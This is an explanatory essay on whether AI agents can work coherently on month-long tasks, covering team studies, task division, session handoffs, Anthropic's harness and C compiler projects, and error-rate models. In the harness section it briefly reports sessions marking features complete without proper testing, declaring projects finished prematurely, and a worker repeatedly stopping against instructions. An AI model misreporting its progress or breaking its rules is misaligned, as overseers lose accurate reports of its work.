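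The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned work and combined the results. In the third, all the agents could discuss the problem with each other. The fourth added some discussion between agents to the orchestrator design. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

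| Test | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software problems | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divided well because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. The best team, led by an orchestrator, raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

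Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that have to be done in order. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks on the grid and crafts the wall. In the team led by an orchestrator, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes a single step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the others used up the budget on messages.

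Averaged over all the tests, teams did about as well as single agents (a change of −0.3%). Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This suggests that teams will matter less for any given task as models improve, though they could still help a lot on longer tasks.

Two features of the study limit how far it applies to month-long work. The tasks are much shorter than a month, and METR's experience with software suggests that short tasks are harder to divide. The researchers also held computing constant and measured success rather than speed. A company that wants a result sooner may be willing to pay for more computing, and a team that uses several times as many tokens as one agent can still finish sooner.

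Kim and colleagues joined the separate agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the agents' poor results are not evidence against making many attempts and keeping the best. RE-Bench, by contrast, scored each attempt and kept only the highest-scoring one. Repeated attempts are worthwhile because the best answer can be chosen, and a team that doesn't choose between answers loses most of the benefit.

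### Difficulty as the time a large team needs

Measuring a month-long task by the hours one person would need doesn't show whether it is one long chain of steps or work that many people could share. According to Cotra, her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed that it might be better to judge a task's intrinsic difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need.

This "team time" approximates the critical path because both limits approach *D* as the team grows. The first term of the upper limit, (*W* − *D*)/*p* + *D*, shrinks towards zero, and the lower limit can't fall below *D*. In the example, the project takes one person 167 hours, or about a month, while 20 people could finish it in at most 46 hours, or just under six working days. With 100 people, the upper limit would be 41 hours, compared with 40 hours on the critical path.

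Real teams have to communicate, so their time stays above *D*. With an hour of discussion per pair, the upper limit in the example is at least about 61 hours for any team size. With six minutes per pair, it falls to 47 hours, at about 36 people. Team time is a good estimate of the critical path when coordination takes little time, and too high when it takes a lot. Adding people makes the estimate worse once the added discussion takes more time than the extra workers save.

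Cotra says that team time and solo time have been very similar in METR's tasks so far, because those tasks take only from a second to about 20 hours. The two may differ more as tasks get longer. Suppose a typical 40-hour task has a critical path of 30 hours and a typical 167-hour task has one of 40 hours. The longer task would then take more than four times as much solo time but only a third more team time.

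Cunningham proposes that an agent's success depends mainly on the critical path. Cotra concludes that, if this is right, an agent that can do week-long tasks would need only a modest improvement to do month-long ones. Its time horizon, which METR measures in solo hours, would rise faster than the exponential trend.

Measuring team time directly would be expensive, because METR would have to hire a large team where it now hires one contractor. Team time would also overstate the difficulty of tasks that involve waiting. Running a business for three months takes a team of any size three months, even if each day's decisions are easy.

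## Whether long projects are chains of short tasks

Team time and solo time could diverge because, as Cotra observes, longer human projects seem easier to divide. If a month-long task is a series of shorter ones, each session needs to stay coherent only long enough to finish its own piece.

### Cotra's argument, from one hour to one year

Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour task such as finding out why a test fails. If one person added a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the faulty line, each would need to know everything the others had seen and done. A one-day task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but one person working alone is probably fastest because the parts depend on each other. The rules of the game depend on how the program draws its graphics, and handling the player's input means changing the main loop.

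A month-long project divides fairly well into smaller tasks. Different people could build an online shop's checkout and its stock panel at the same time, and even a person working alone may benefit from writing a design and a list of smaller jobs. People can nearly always split a project that takes years of labour into milestones and share it among a team.

Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme version of this is true, an agent that could consistently do roughly 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, and worker agents would each carry out one piece. All of them would keep records good enough that none had to build up a long-term picture of the whole project.

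Cotra thinks dividing long projects into short tasks probably won't fully work. Even when teams track their goals formally, it helps a lot if everyone has an intuitive sense of the bigger picture, which tickets (the short job descriptions that software teams work from) don't fully capture. She also guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no sense of the whole to carry it out might take two months. Still, she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheaper and more patient than people and could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team ever does.

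Completing 80-hour tasks "consistently" is a demanding condition. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so an agent that completed 80-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours, or two to three working months. With the slope used earlier, an agent that had just reached a one-month horizon would complete 80-hour tasks about 65% of the time. It would need shorter pieces than Cotra's, and projects divide less cleanly into shorter pieces.

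METR also deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to divide, as Cotra notes. If it chose month-long tasks the same way, they would be unusual among month-long projects, and her argument would apply less well to them than to most work.

### How much each worker knows about the rest

People divide most long projects into pieces, but the pieces may still need a shared understanding. Cotra gives counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse as an example of a task that doesn't need one. One reader might take ten hours, but 300 people could take a page each and finish in about a minute without knowing the plot.

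In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), which describes an experiment at the nonprofit Ought, Goldhaber and Evans use a stricter test than whether people can share out the work. They call a piece of work self-contained if someone can do it without knowing about the larger task. For example, someone could solve a self-contained piece of a physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it is about physics. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for solving hard problems by dividing them into such pieces. Ordinary teams don't work this way, because everyone on them knows what the team is trying to do.

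Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes how its author and two friends built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year of work. One built the server that stored documents, another the toolbar and other controls, and the third the web page that connected everything. The project divided easily, as Cotra would predict, but each person could also keep the entire system in mind. Each wrote about a third of the product, drawing on months of knowledge about the rest.

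The author's later company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for analysing log data. Midway through, its largest customer left. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. The team spent several years extending that capability, work that nobody could have written into the first year's tickets.

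Second Thoughts argues that workers learn from each piece of a project they finish. A developer understands the problem slightly better after each one, and 20 of these small lessons may add up to a reason to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, nobody combines the lessons.

This is a good reason to doubt that agents with 80-hour horizons could handle projects of any size. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could handle month-long tasks. Scalyr was about 1,200 times as large as a month-long task, whereas Writely was 12 times as large and, by its author's account, needed little big-picture thinking. Agents can also write down what they learn, although they may not see that a small lesson is worth recording until they have learned the other 19.

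### Programming in ten-minute shifts

From September to November 2018, Goldhaber tested how well people could work on a problem when each of them spent only a short time on it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

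Each player had ten minutes. The first received only the puzzle and started writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player took over both, having seen none of the work until then. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

Ought (2018) counted 281 attempts at 40 problems, which took about 47 hours in total. The players solved four of the problems. According to Goldhaber and Evans, one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of about 70 minutes per problem, which is within that range, but 15 of the problems got fewer than five attempts and may have run out of players.

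Much of each shift went on catching up. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Suppose a problem needs *W* minutes of useful work, and each shift lasts *s* minutes, of which the player spends *r* reading. The total time is then

$$T = W\cdot\frac{s}{s-r}$$

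With ten-minute shifts, an hour of useful work takes two hours if reading takes five minutes of each shift, and five hours if it takes eight. If reading takes all ten, the work never gets done. With one-hour shifts and ten minutes of reading, the same work takes only 72 minutes. Agents read much faster than people, but a month-long project gives a newcomer much more to read.

Mistakes also carried over from shift to shift. The longest relay involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it probably failed in part because of one wrong line of code. Nobody could find the mistake in ten minutes, since that required understanding both the problem and the program. Players were often strangers and couldn't be sure that the code they inherited was correct.

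Most players began by trying to make as much progress as they could, and it took them several attempts to learn that preparing the next person's shift was often more useful. Ought found that it helped to restate the problem more simply, write tests for the parts and keep a list of next steps. In one puzzle about prime numbers, a player had noted that the group needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. The next player could write this check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle, but somebody had to understand the puzzle to work out that the check was needed.

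The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, and some players might never have solved these puzzles, however long they had. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient.

### Questions that branch into smaller questions

Ought also built Mosaic, a program that arranged the work as a tree. Participants could answer a question or pass narrower questions to other people, who saw only their own part. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten used it on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each part. Divided this way, questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours. Ought still thought that its participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more practice and time.

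Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that dividing any task of interesting complexity required "extremely large trees of work". Ought therefore switched to dividing the evaluation of answers, which is often easier than producing them. Those trees also grew large, and one involved 22 people, 42 questions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

In its next experiment, Ought (2020) limited the trees to a few steps. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and built arguments for true and false claims about them. Each judge saw one step of an argument and estimated whether it was valid. With settings chosen afterwards to keep false claims out, the judges together classified 34 of 49 claims correctly but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones.

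Some of the mistakes happened because the necessary context didn't fit into any one step. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks across the review made this clear, including one that a character was a college graduate, but they were hard to condense into a 200-character quote. A ticket can similarly leave out context that is spread across a whole project.

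All these tasks would take one person at most an hour and a half, and Cotra expects tasks that short to divide badly. Ought's results therefore support the first step of her argument but don't test the later ones. An 80-hour piece is 480 times as long as a Relay shift and leaves far more time to read about the rest of the project.

Agents can already benefit from dividing short tasks. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (*OneDayAgent*, 2026) gave an agent 104 everyday requests, such as researching a topic and turning the results into a report. When the agent worked on each request without splitting it, it scored 0.771 out of 1 and took 27.6 minutes on average. When the harness first split each request into at most six sequential subtasks, the score rose to 0.804 and the time to 38.1 minutes. The agent could still see the original request during each subtask, so the subtasks weren't self-contained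 in Ought's sense. Even so, Zheng and colleagues warn that completing every subtask doesn't guarantee that the result meets the request, because the agent can lose track of an early requirement.

### An online shop that takes one developer a month

In an invented example, a developer spends 167 hours on an online shop, 139 building it and 28 correcting a design mistake discovered late.

| Piece | Hours to build | How it connects to the other pieces | Hours to correct later |
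|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 20 | Read the stock count to show what is available | 1 |
| Stock | 16 | Keeps one count per product | 10 |
| Basket and checkout | 28 | Reads the count and subtracts what customers buy | 5 |
| Payments | 20 | Takes an order number and an amount, and reports whether the customer paid | 0 |
| Orders and emails | 16 | Records what each customer bought and whether it has shipped | 6 |
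| Staff panel | 15 | Displays and edits stock and orders | 6 |
| Refunds | 12 | Returns money and adds items back to the count | – |
| Joining and testing | 12 | Uses every piece | – |
| **Total** | **139** | | **28** |

After 115 hours, the developer has finished the first six pieces and starts on refunds. The plan was to refund the customer and add the item back to the stock count. But a customer whose parcel got lost should get a refund even though no item comes back. Another customer may return a broken item that the shop can't resell, or get the money today and post the item next week. The shop therefore has to record each item's location and condition, which a single count can't do.

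The developer now has to reopen five finished pieces. The stock piece needs a new way of storing items, and the product pages and checkout have to stop relying on the old count. Orders must record refunds and returns separately, and staff need a way to mark an item as lost, broken or fit for sale. Only the payments piece can stay as it is, because it never used the stock count.

If seven workers had each built one piece from a ticket, the refund worker might never have discovered the problem. That worker could have written code that returned the money and added the item to stock, as the ticket specified, and passed every test for the piece. The shop would then have sold items that were lost, broken or still in the post. A lone developer could make the same mistake but would be more likely to notice it, having also written the checkout that sells whatever the stock count shows as available.

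Short pieces would suffice from the start only if the planner foresaw that refunds and returns are separate events that can happen weeks apart, and that a returned item may not be fit for sale. Foreseeing only that the stock piece might change would still help. The planner could then tell the other workers never to read the count directly, but to query the stock piece for whether an item is available, which programmers call information hiding. This would save the six hours spent correcting the product pages and checkout, but the other 22 hours of work would remain because it adds new features.

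The planner doesn't have to foresee everything if workers can report surprises and somebody can reopen finished pieces. If each of the five reopened pieces went to a new worker who needed two hours to learn it, the correction would take 38 hours instead of 28, a modest increase for a month-long project. But the refund worker must know enough about the shop to recognise a surprise, and the workers need permission to depart from the plan. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows constrain complex work in crowdsourcing, where organisers divide a job among many people online.

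A human developer could also ask the shop's owner how refunds should work. None of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person, so its time horizons don't show whether an agent would get such help on a longer project.

### What a good plan costs

Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly into short tasks would take two months of planning, or a third of the project's length. If the same ratio held for shorter projects, planning a month-long task would take about 56 hours. An agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make that plan as a single task. Working alone, it could plan projects of up to 240 hours, or about six weeks.

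Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, so planning it would take 334 hours, and the agent would have to divide the planning as well. Planning that division would take 111 hours, which is still more than 80, so it would need another 37 hours of planning. The agents would spend 482 hours on plans before anybody started building. Plans may also be harder to divide than the work they describe, because a planner has to see the whole project to find good places to divide it. Under these assumptions, planning time is a much bigger obstacle to Cotra's claim about projects of any size than to month-long tasks.

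Some projects come with much of the planning already done. In March 2026, when the best agent on METR's tasks had a horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that agents seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software. Her examples were a browser, a C compiler and a new version of an existing game. Published standards describe how web pages and C programs should behave, and the old game shows what the new one should do, which probably saves the agents a lot of planning. An online shop for a business with its own refund rules has no such standard.

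Planners can also start with a rougher division and revise it as they go, as Cursor's planners did by creating new tasks during each cycle. Cotra's two months is the time needed to divide the work so cleanly that workers don't need to understand the whole project. A rougher plan takes less time at the start, but workers then need to know more about each other's pieces and have to reopen more of them later.

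### A year on one conjecture

Cotra suggests a possible exception to the rule that long projects divide well into short tasks. A mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough may be doing a "real" year-long task. No one can list the pieces in advance, because most of the work is finding out which pieces the proof needs.

A mathematician's year of work on one problem may still consist of short attempts. She might spend a few days on one approach, find out why it fails and choose another. A new agent session could make each attempt if the notes explained why the earlier ones had failed well enough to guide the next choice. If the breakthrough depends on a feel for the problem that she can't put into words, notes won't be enough.

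The time spent on a problem doesn't settle which of these is true. Scholl (2025) points out in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, yet it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. A year on a conjecture can include months on approaches that a luckier mathematician would never have tried.

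Once somebody has found a proof, others can divide it into very small pieces. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did this with a proof that mathematicians had already found.

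## How work passes from one agent session to the next

Even a project that divides cleanly needs a way to carry results from one piece to the next, because long projects produce far more text than one session's context window can hold. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 6,000 times.

### Why performance falls before the window is full

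At each step, the harness adds the model's reply, its command and the result to the context, which grows until the session ends or something removes text. As the context grows, the model gets worse at using what it contains, which developers call context rot. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) warns that this can happen well before the window is full, especially when the relevant detail is surrounded by a lot of distracting text.

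Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons why models become less reliable as their context grows. A language model relates every token to every other token, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Training data also typically contains more short texts than long ones, so models are trained less on connections across a long context. The decline is gradual and some models suffer less than others, but Anthropic expects it to affect context windows of every size for the foreseeable future. A larger window would let a session run longer, but the model would still work less reliably at the end than at the beginning.

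### Summaries, notes and repositories

One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when the context window is nearly full and continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent also gets back the five files it opened most recently. Compaction discards most raw command output, which the agent usually doesn't need again. The mildest form deletes only old command results.

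Compaction fails when the summary leaves out something that matters later. In the online shop from the previous section, an early remark that parcels sometimes get lost has no bearing on the product pages or the checkout, so a summary could easily omit it before work on refunds starts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that makes such losses recoverable by storing a complete log outside the context window. The agent can reread any part of the log, but it has no particular reason to look for a remark it doesn't know about.

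Compaction is much better than nothing. Zheng and colleagues left their harness's memory functions on in every version of OneDayAgent they compared. Without them, the agent overflowed its context window or lost track of its work and couldn't finish, even though the tasks were everyday requests that took under an hour on average.

Agents can also write notes to files, which remain after the session ends. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept maps of the places it had explored while playing Pokémon and counted its training steps into the thousands. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and carried on. Notes keep only what the agent considered worth writing down, and a wrong note can mislead every session that reads it.

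*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project at Salesforce that used notes to pass work between sessions. The system reproduced a published result about why a form of AI training becomes unstable, with a person attending to it once a day. A main session woke 211 times. Each time, it read the current state from files, decided what to do next and wrote the new state back. The harness didn't let it stop until it had saved this state. The system reset the main session's context 47 times, and each time the work resumed from the files. The system also ran 438 worker sessions, which did most of the detailed work.

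The project also showed that writing a lesson down may not be enough. One worker stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave expensive machines idle. The system added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness then blocked workers from stopping while their jobs were running, and the problem did not recur.

Second Thoughts objected that when a project is divided, nobody combines the small lessons that separate workers learn. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a partial answer called "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions and stored notes for patterns a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes. Because it reviews the sessions as well as the notes, it could find a lesson that no agent recorded.

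In software projects, the work itself is a record of what earlier sessions did. Programmers usually keep their files in git, a version control program that stores each saved version with a message describing the change. A new session can read this history and return to a working version if something breaks. It can also rerun the tests to check which features work instead of trusting a note, though tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The finished code rarely shows which other approaches failed and why, unless an agent writes that down.

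### Subagents and the largest context

An agent can also hand a piece of work to a subagent, which starts with an empty context window and returns only its result. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent never sees the rest, so it can't notice a clue that the subagent overlooked or left out.

Suppose a task has ten parts that each take 30,000 tokens of work. An agent that does them all in one session ends up with 300,000 tokens in its context. If it instead writes a 5,000-token briefing for each of ten subagents and gets back 2,000 tokens from each, its context reaches 70,000 tokens and each subagent's reaches 35,000. The total rises from 300,000 tokens to 420,000, because each briefing appears in two contexts and the main agent has to read the results, but the largest context shrinks by more than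 three quarters.

The total determines much of the cost, but the largest context matters more for coherence because a model reasons over one window at a time, and text in another agent's window can't distract it. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence et al., 2026) tested this on 64 long tasks that came with written instructions for parts of the work. In one arrangement, the agent loaded the instructions into its own context and followed them. In the other, it passed each part to a subagent that had the relevant instructions.

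With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, using subagents reduced the largest context on more than 80% of tasks, though it used substantially more tokens in total. Subagents also completed more tasks than a single context did when the instructions stated what information each subagent needed and what it had to return. Few of the benchmark's original instructions did this, and with the original instructions a single context worked as well or better. When the researchers added irrelevant tools to lengthen the context, performance fell less with subagents.

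Piriyakulkij and colleagues derived the successful instructions from earlier successful attempts at the same tasks, so a good way of dividing each task was already known. Both arrangements used these instructions, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show that an agent could write equally clear instructions for a month-long task that nobody has done before.

### A routine for agents working in shifts

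Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a series of sessions to engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the last. Ought's relay programmers worked under almost the same conditions. Anthropic's agents, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Given only a short request, they couldn't produce a production-quality result with compaction alone.

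Anthropic gave the first session a different job from the rest. That session wrote a script for starting the website, opened a progress log, made the first git commit, and expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, such as a "New Chat" button that starts a fresh conversation. It marked every feature as failing. Later sessions could change that mark but had strict instructions not to delete or rewrite the tests.

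Each later session then followed the same routine:

1. Read the progress log and the recent history in git.
2. Choose the most important unfinished feature from the list.
3. Start the website and check that its basic functions still work, repairing them first if necessary.
4. Build the feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark the feature as passing only if it works, save the code and update the log.

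The routine addressed failures that Anthropic had seen in earlier attempts:

| What went wrong | What the harness changed |
|---|---|
| A session tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left a feature half finished | Each session works on one feature |
| A later session saw that much of the website existed and declared the project finished | The list shows which features still fail |
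| A session left bugs or undocumented changes behind | Sessions check the website at the start, then save their work and write notes at the end |
| A session marked a feature as complete without testing it properly | The agent tests each feature in a browser |
| A session spent its time working out how to run the website | The first session writes a start-up script |

Anthropic reported that testing in a browser made a dramatic difference but didn't catch every bug. The agent couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, for example, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic developed the routine for websites and left open how well it would work in fields such as scientific research.

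Newer models made parts of such harnesses unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when its context appeared to be running out. Compaction didn't prevent this, so Anthropic had to end the model's sessions and start fresh ones. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this and could build an application in one continuous session with compaction. Opus 4.6 also no longer needed the harness to divide the work into features. It worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, though a separate agent that checked the result still found missing functions.

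### A C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run.

The harness started each agent in a fresh session and started another when that session ended. There was no manager agent, and the agents could communicate only through the shared repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed the file. Each task had its own lock file, whereas Cursor's agents had shared a single file and spent most of their time waiting for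 locks on it.

Every new session had to work out the state of the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed documentation and progress files. When an agent got stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of approaches that had failed. The tests printed only a few lines and sent the details to a log, to avoid filling the agent's context. Agents could also run a quick 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, while different agents' samples together covered all the files.

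Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by adding a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This let different agents find and fix different bugs.

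The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working version of Linux for three families of processors, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the code it generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the Linux limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

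Willison (2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed, but concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding. Carlini considered the code reasonable, though nowhere near what an expert would write.

If all 16 agents ran without a break, they worked for 16 × 336 = 5,376 hours. Dividing this by 2,000 sessions gives an upper estimate for the average session:

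| | Whole project | Average session |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 336 hours | At most about 2.7 hours |
| Tokens written | 140 million | About 70,000 |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $10 |

The project lasted about 125 times as long as that average. The agents may well have spent much of each session waiting for tests, since a model that writes 100 tokens per second would take only about 12 minutes to write 70,000.

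Nobody has timed a person writing the same compiler, but Carlini says that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to do it himself. The compiler would very probably have taken one expert more than a month. So the project is good evidence against the premise that a handover between sessions always loses something the work depends on. The evidence applies best to software that is as well specified and as easy to test as a compiler.

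Even here, the handoffs had limits. Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic tests to block such changes, but new features and fixes still caused frequent breakage, and he couldn't remove several of the compiler's defects. He thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Better notes might have helped, but so might a model that could understand more of the compiler at once.

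Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he was the only participant who could remember the whole two weeks. He set the goals and some features of the design, found test suites, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He also recognised why all the agents had got stuck on the kernel.

### Five sessions a day on eight repositories

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a smaller arrangement in which a person approves every change. Five times a day, a computer at the developer's home starts a session that looks for work in eight of his repositories. The session repairs failing tests first, then handles his comments on earlier changes and the tasks he has filed. Subagents write the code, and a separate model reviews each change without seeing the reasoning behind it.

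Holloran decides what to merge. In one November run, the agents proposed 36 changes, and he accepted 33 within a few hours. When an agent needs a decision from him, it writes the question in a file instead of guessing, and a later session can continue once he answers. The agents have written 98 notes about things that went wrong, some of which correct earlier notes.

Five months at this rate comes to about 750 scheduled sessions. The arrangement shows that short sessions can keep useful work going for a long time, but most of the tasks seem small and separate. Under METR's rule, such work would count as many short tasks, however long it lasted.

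### Where the coherence is

Some of the coherence in these projects comes from the model. Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same challenge. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In a more controlled comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran five models in the same harness, and the scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.821 out of 1.

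The files and tests matter too, since OneDayAgent couldn't finish its tasks without its memory functions. Chen and colleagues found repeatedly in their survey that a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks, but they consider it an open question how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. Nijkamp and colleagues go further, arguing that the ability to keep working for days lies in the harness "rather than in the model itself". Their ten-day project is evidence that a harness can preserve a goal through dozens of resets. But it was a single project with no comparison between models, so it can't show that a weaker model would have succeeded in the same harness.

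Whether such a system is one agent depends partly on what has to persist. Nijkamp and colleagues treat theirs as one because the same goal, plans and past decisions guided the work throughout. On this view, an agent is still the same after its session is replaced if it can pick up its files and continue, so theirs stayed coherent for ten days.

Others define the agent as whatever chooses the next action. Chen and colleagues define it as the model and the method of prompting it, and treat the harness as separate. Piriyakulkij and colleagues count a subagent as distinct from the main agent, even if both use the same model, because it starts separately and exchanges only inputs and outputs with the main agent. Successive sessions that share only files would seem to be separate agents by the same standard. A later session also has no access to the reasons for an earlier session's choices unless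 they were recorded, and some understanding may be impossible to write down.

If the whole system counts as one agent, it stayed coherent for the two weeks it took to write the compiler, with Carlini's help. But nearly 2,000 agents wrote it, working for less than three hours each on average, if each session counts separately. The compiler would count the same toward METR's time horizon either way.

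## How errors build up over a long task and how checking stops them

An agent that works in short sessions doesn't have to remember a whole project, but it can make new mistakes in each session. The last premise of the argument for month-long coherence is that nothing outside a session reliably catches the errors made in it. How much this premise matters depends on how quickly errors build up and how many of them a checker would have to catch.

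### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success declines with task length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. These are the minutes a human would need, not minutes on the agent's clock. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

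$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The agent's horizon is then its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by working a second day.

The model holds exactly if a task is a long chain of equal steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents failed in roughly this way and were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

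Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well overall as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

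### A month of work in 21 pieces

Recent models have reached a horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a task of 21 eight-hour days (168 hours) in one run with probability 2<sup>−4.2</sup>, or about 5%.

If the harness cuts the task into 21 eight-hour pieces, the agent completes each piece with probability 2<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 87%. The chance that all 21 succeed is 0.87<sup>21</sup>, again about 5%. Splitting alone doesn't improve the chance of success, because the agent still has to get the same 168 hours of work right.

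If a perfect checker tests each piece and the agent gets up to three attempts at it, a piece fails only when all three attempts fail. That happens about 0.2% of the time, so the chance of completing all 21 pieces rises to about 96%. The retries add little work, since the agent makes about 24 eight-hour attempts on average instead of 21. If the checker could test only the finished month of work, the agent would need about 56 month-long attempts to have the same chance of success.

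Real checkers miss things. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is good and *f* the share of bad attempts that the checker accepts. If the agent can keep trying until the checker accepts something, and the checker never rejects good work, the accepted piece is good with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| Share of bad attempts the checker accepts | Chance that an accepted piece is good | Chance that all 21 pieces are good |
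|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 5% |
| 50% | 93% | 22% |
| 25% | 96% | 46% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 73% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 97% |

Even if the agent can make unlimited attempts, the project has only a 22% chance of success when the checker misses half of the bad attempts, because the agent never redoes bad work that the checker has accepted. For the project to have a 50% chance, the checker has to catch more than three quarters of the bad attempts.

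The example assumes that pieces and retries fail independently. But the agent may never be able to do some pieces, just as GPT-5 failed one-third of two-hour tasks on every attempt. If half of the failures in the example came from such pieces, a perfect checker and three attempts would give a 24% chance of success instead of 96%.

It also assumes that the plan is correct and that combining the pieces adds no errors. The online shop's refund code could pass all its own tests and still break the shop. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) takes the logic of splitting to its extreme, where an agent that could do every one-second task could automate the entire economy. Ho considers this absurd because small pieces depend heavily on context and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a success or failure.

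### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

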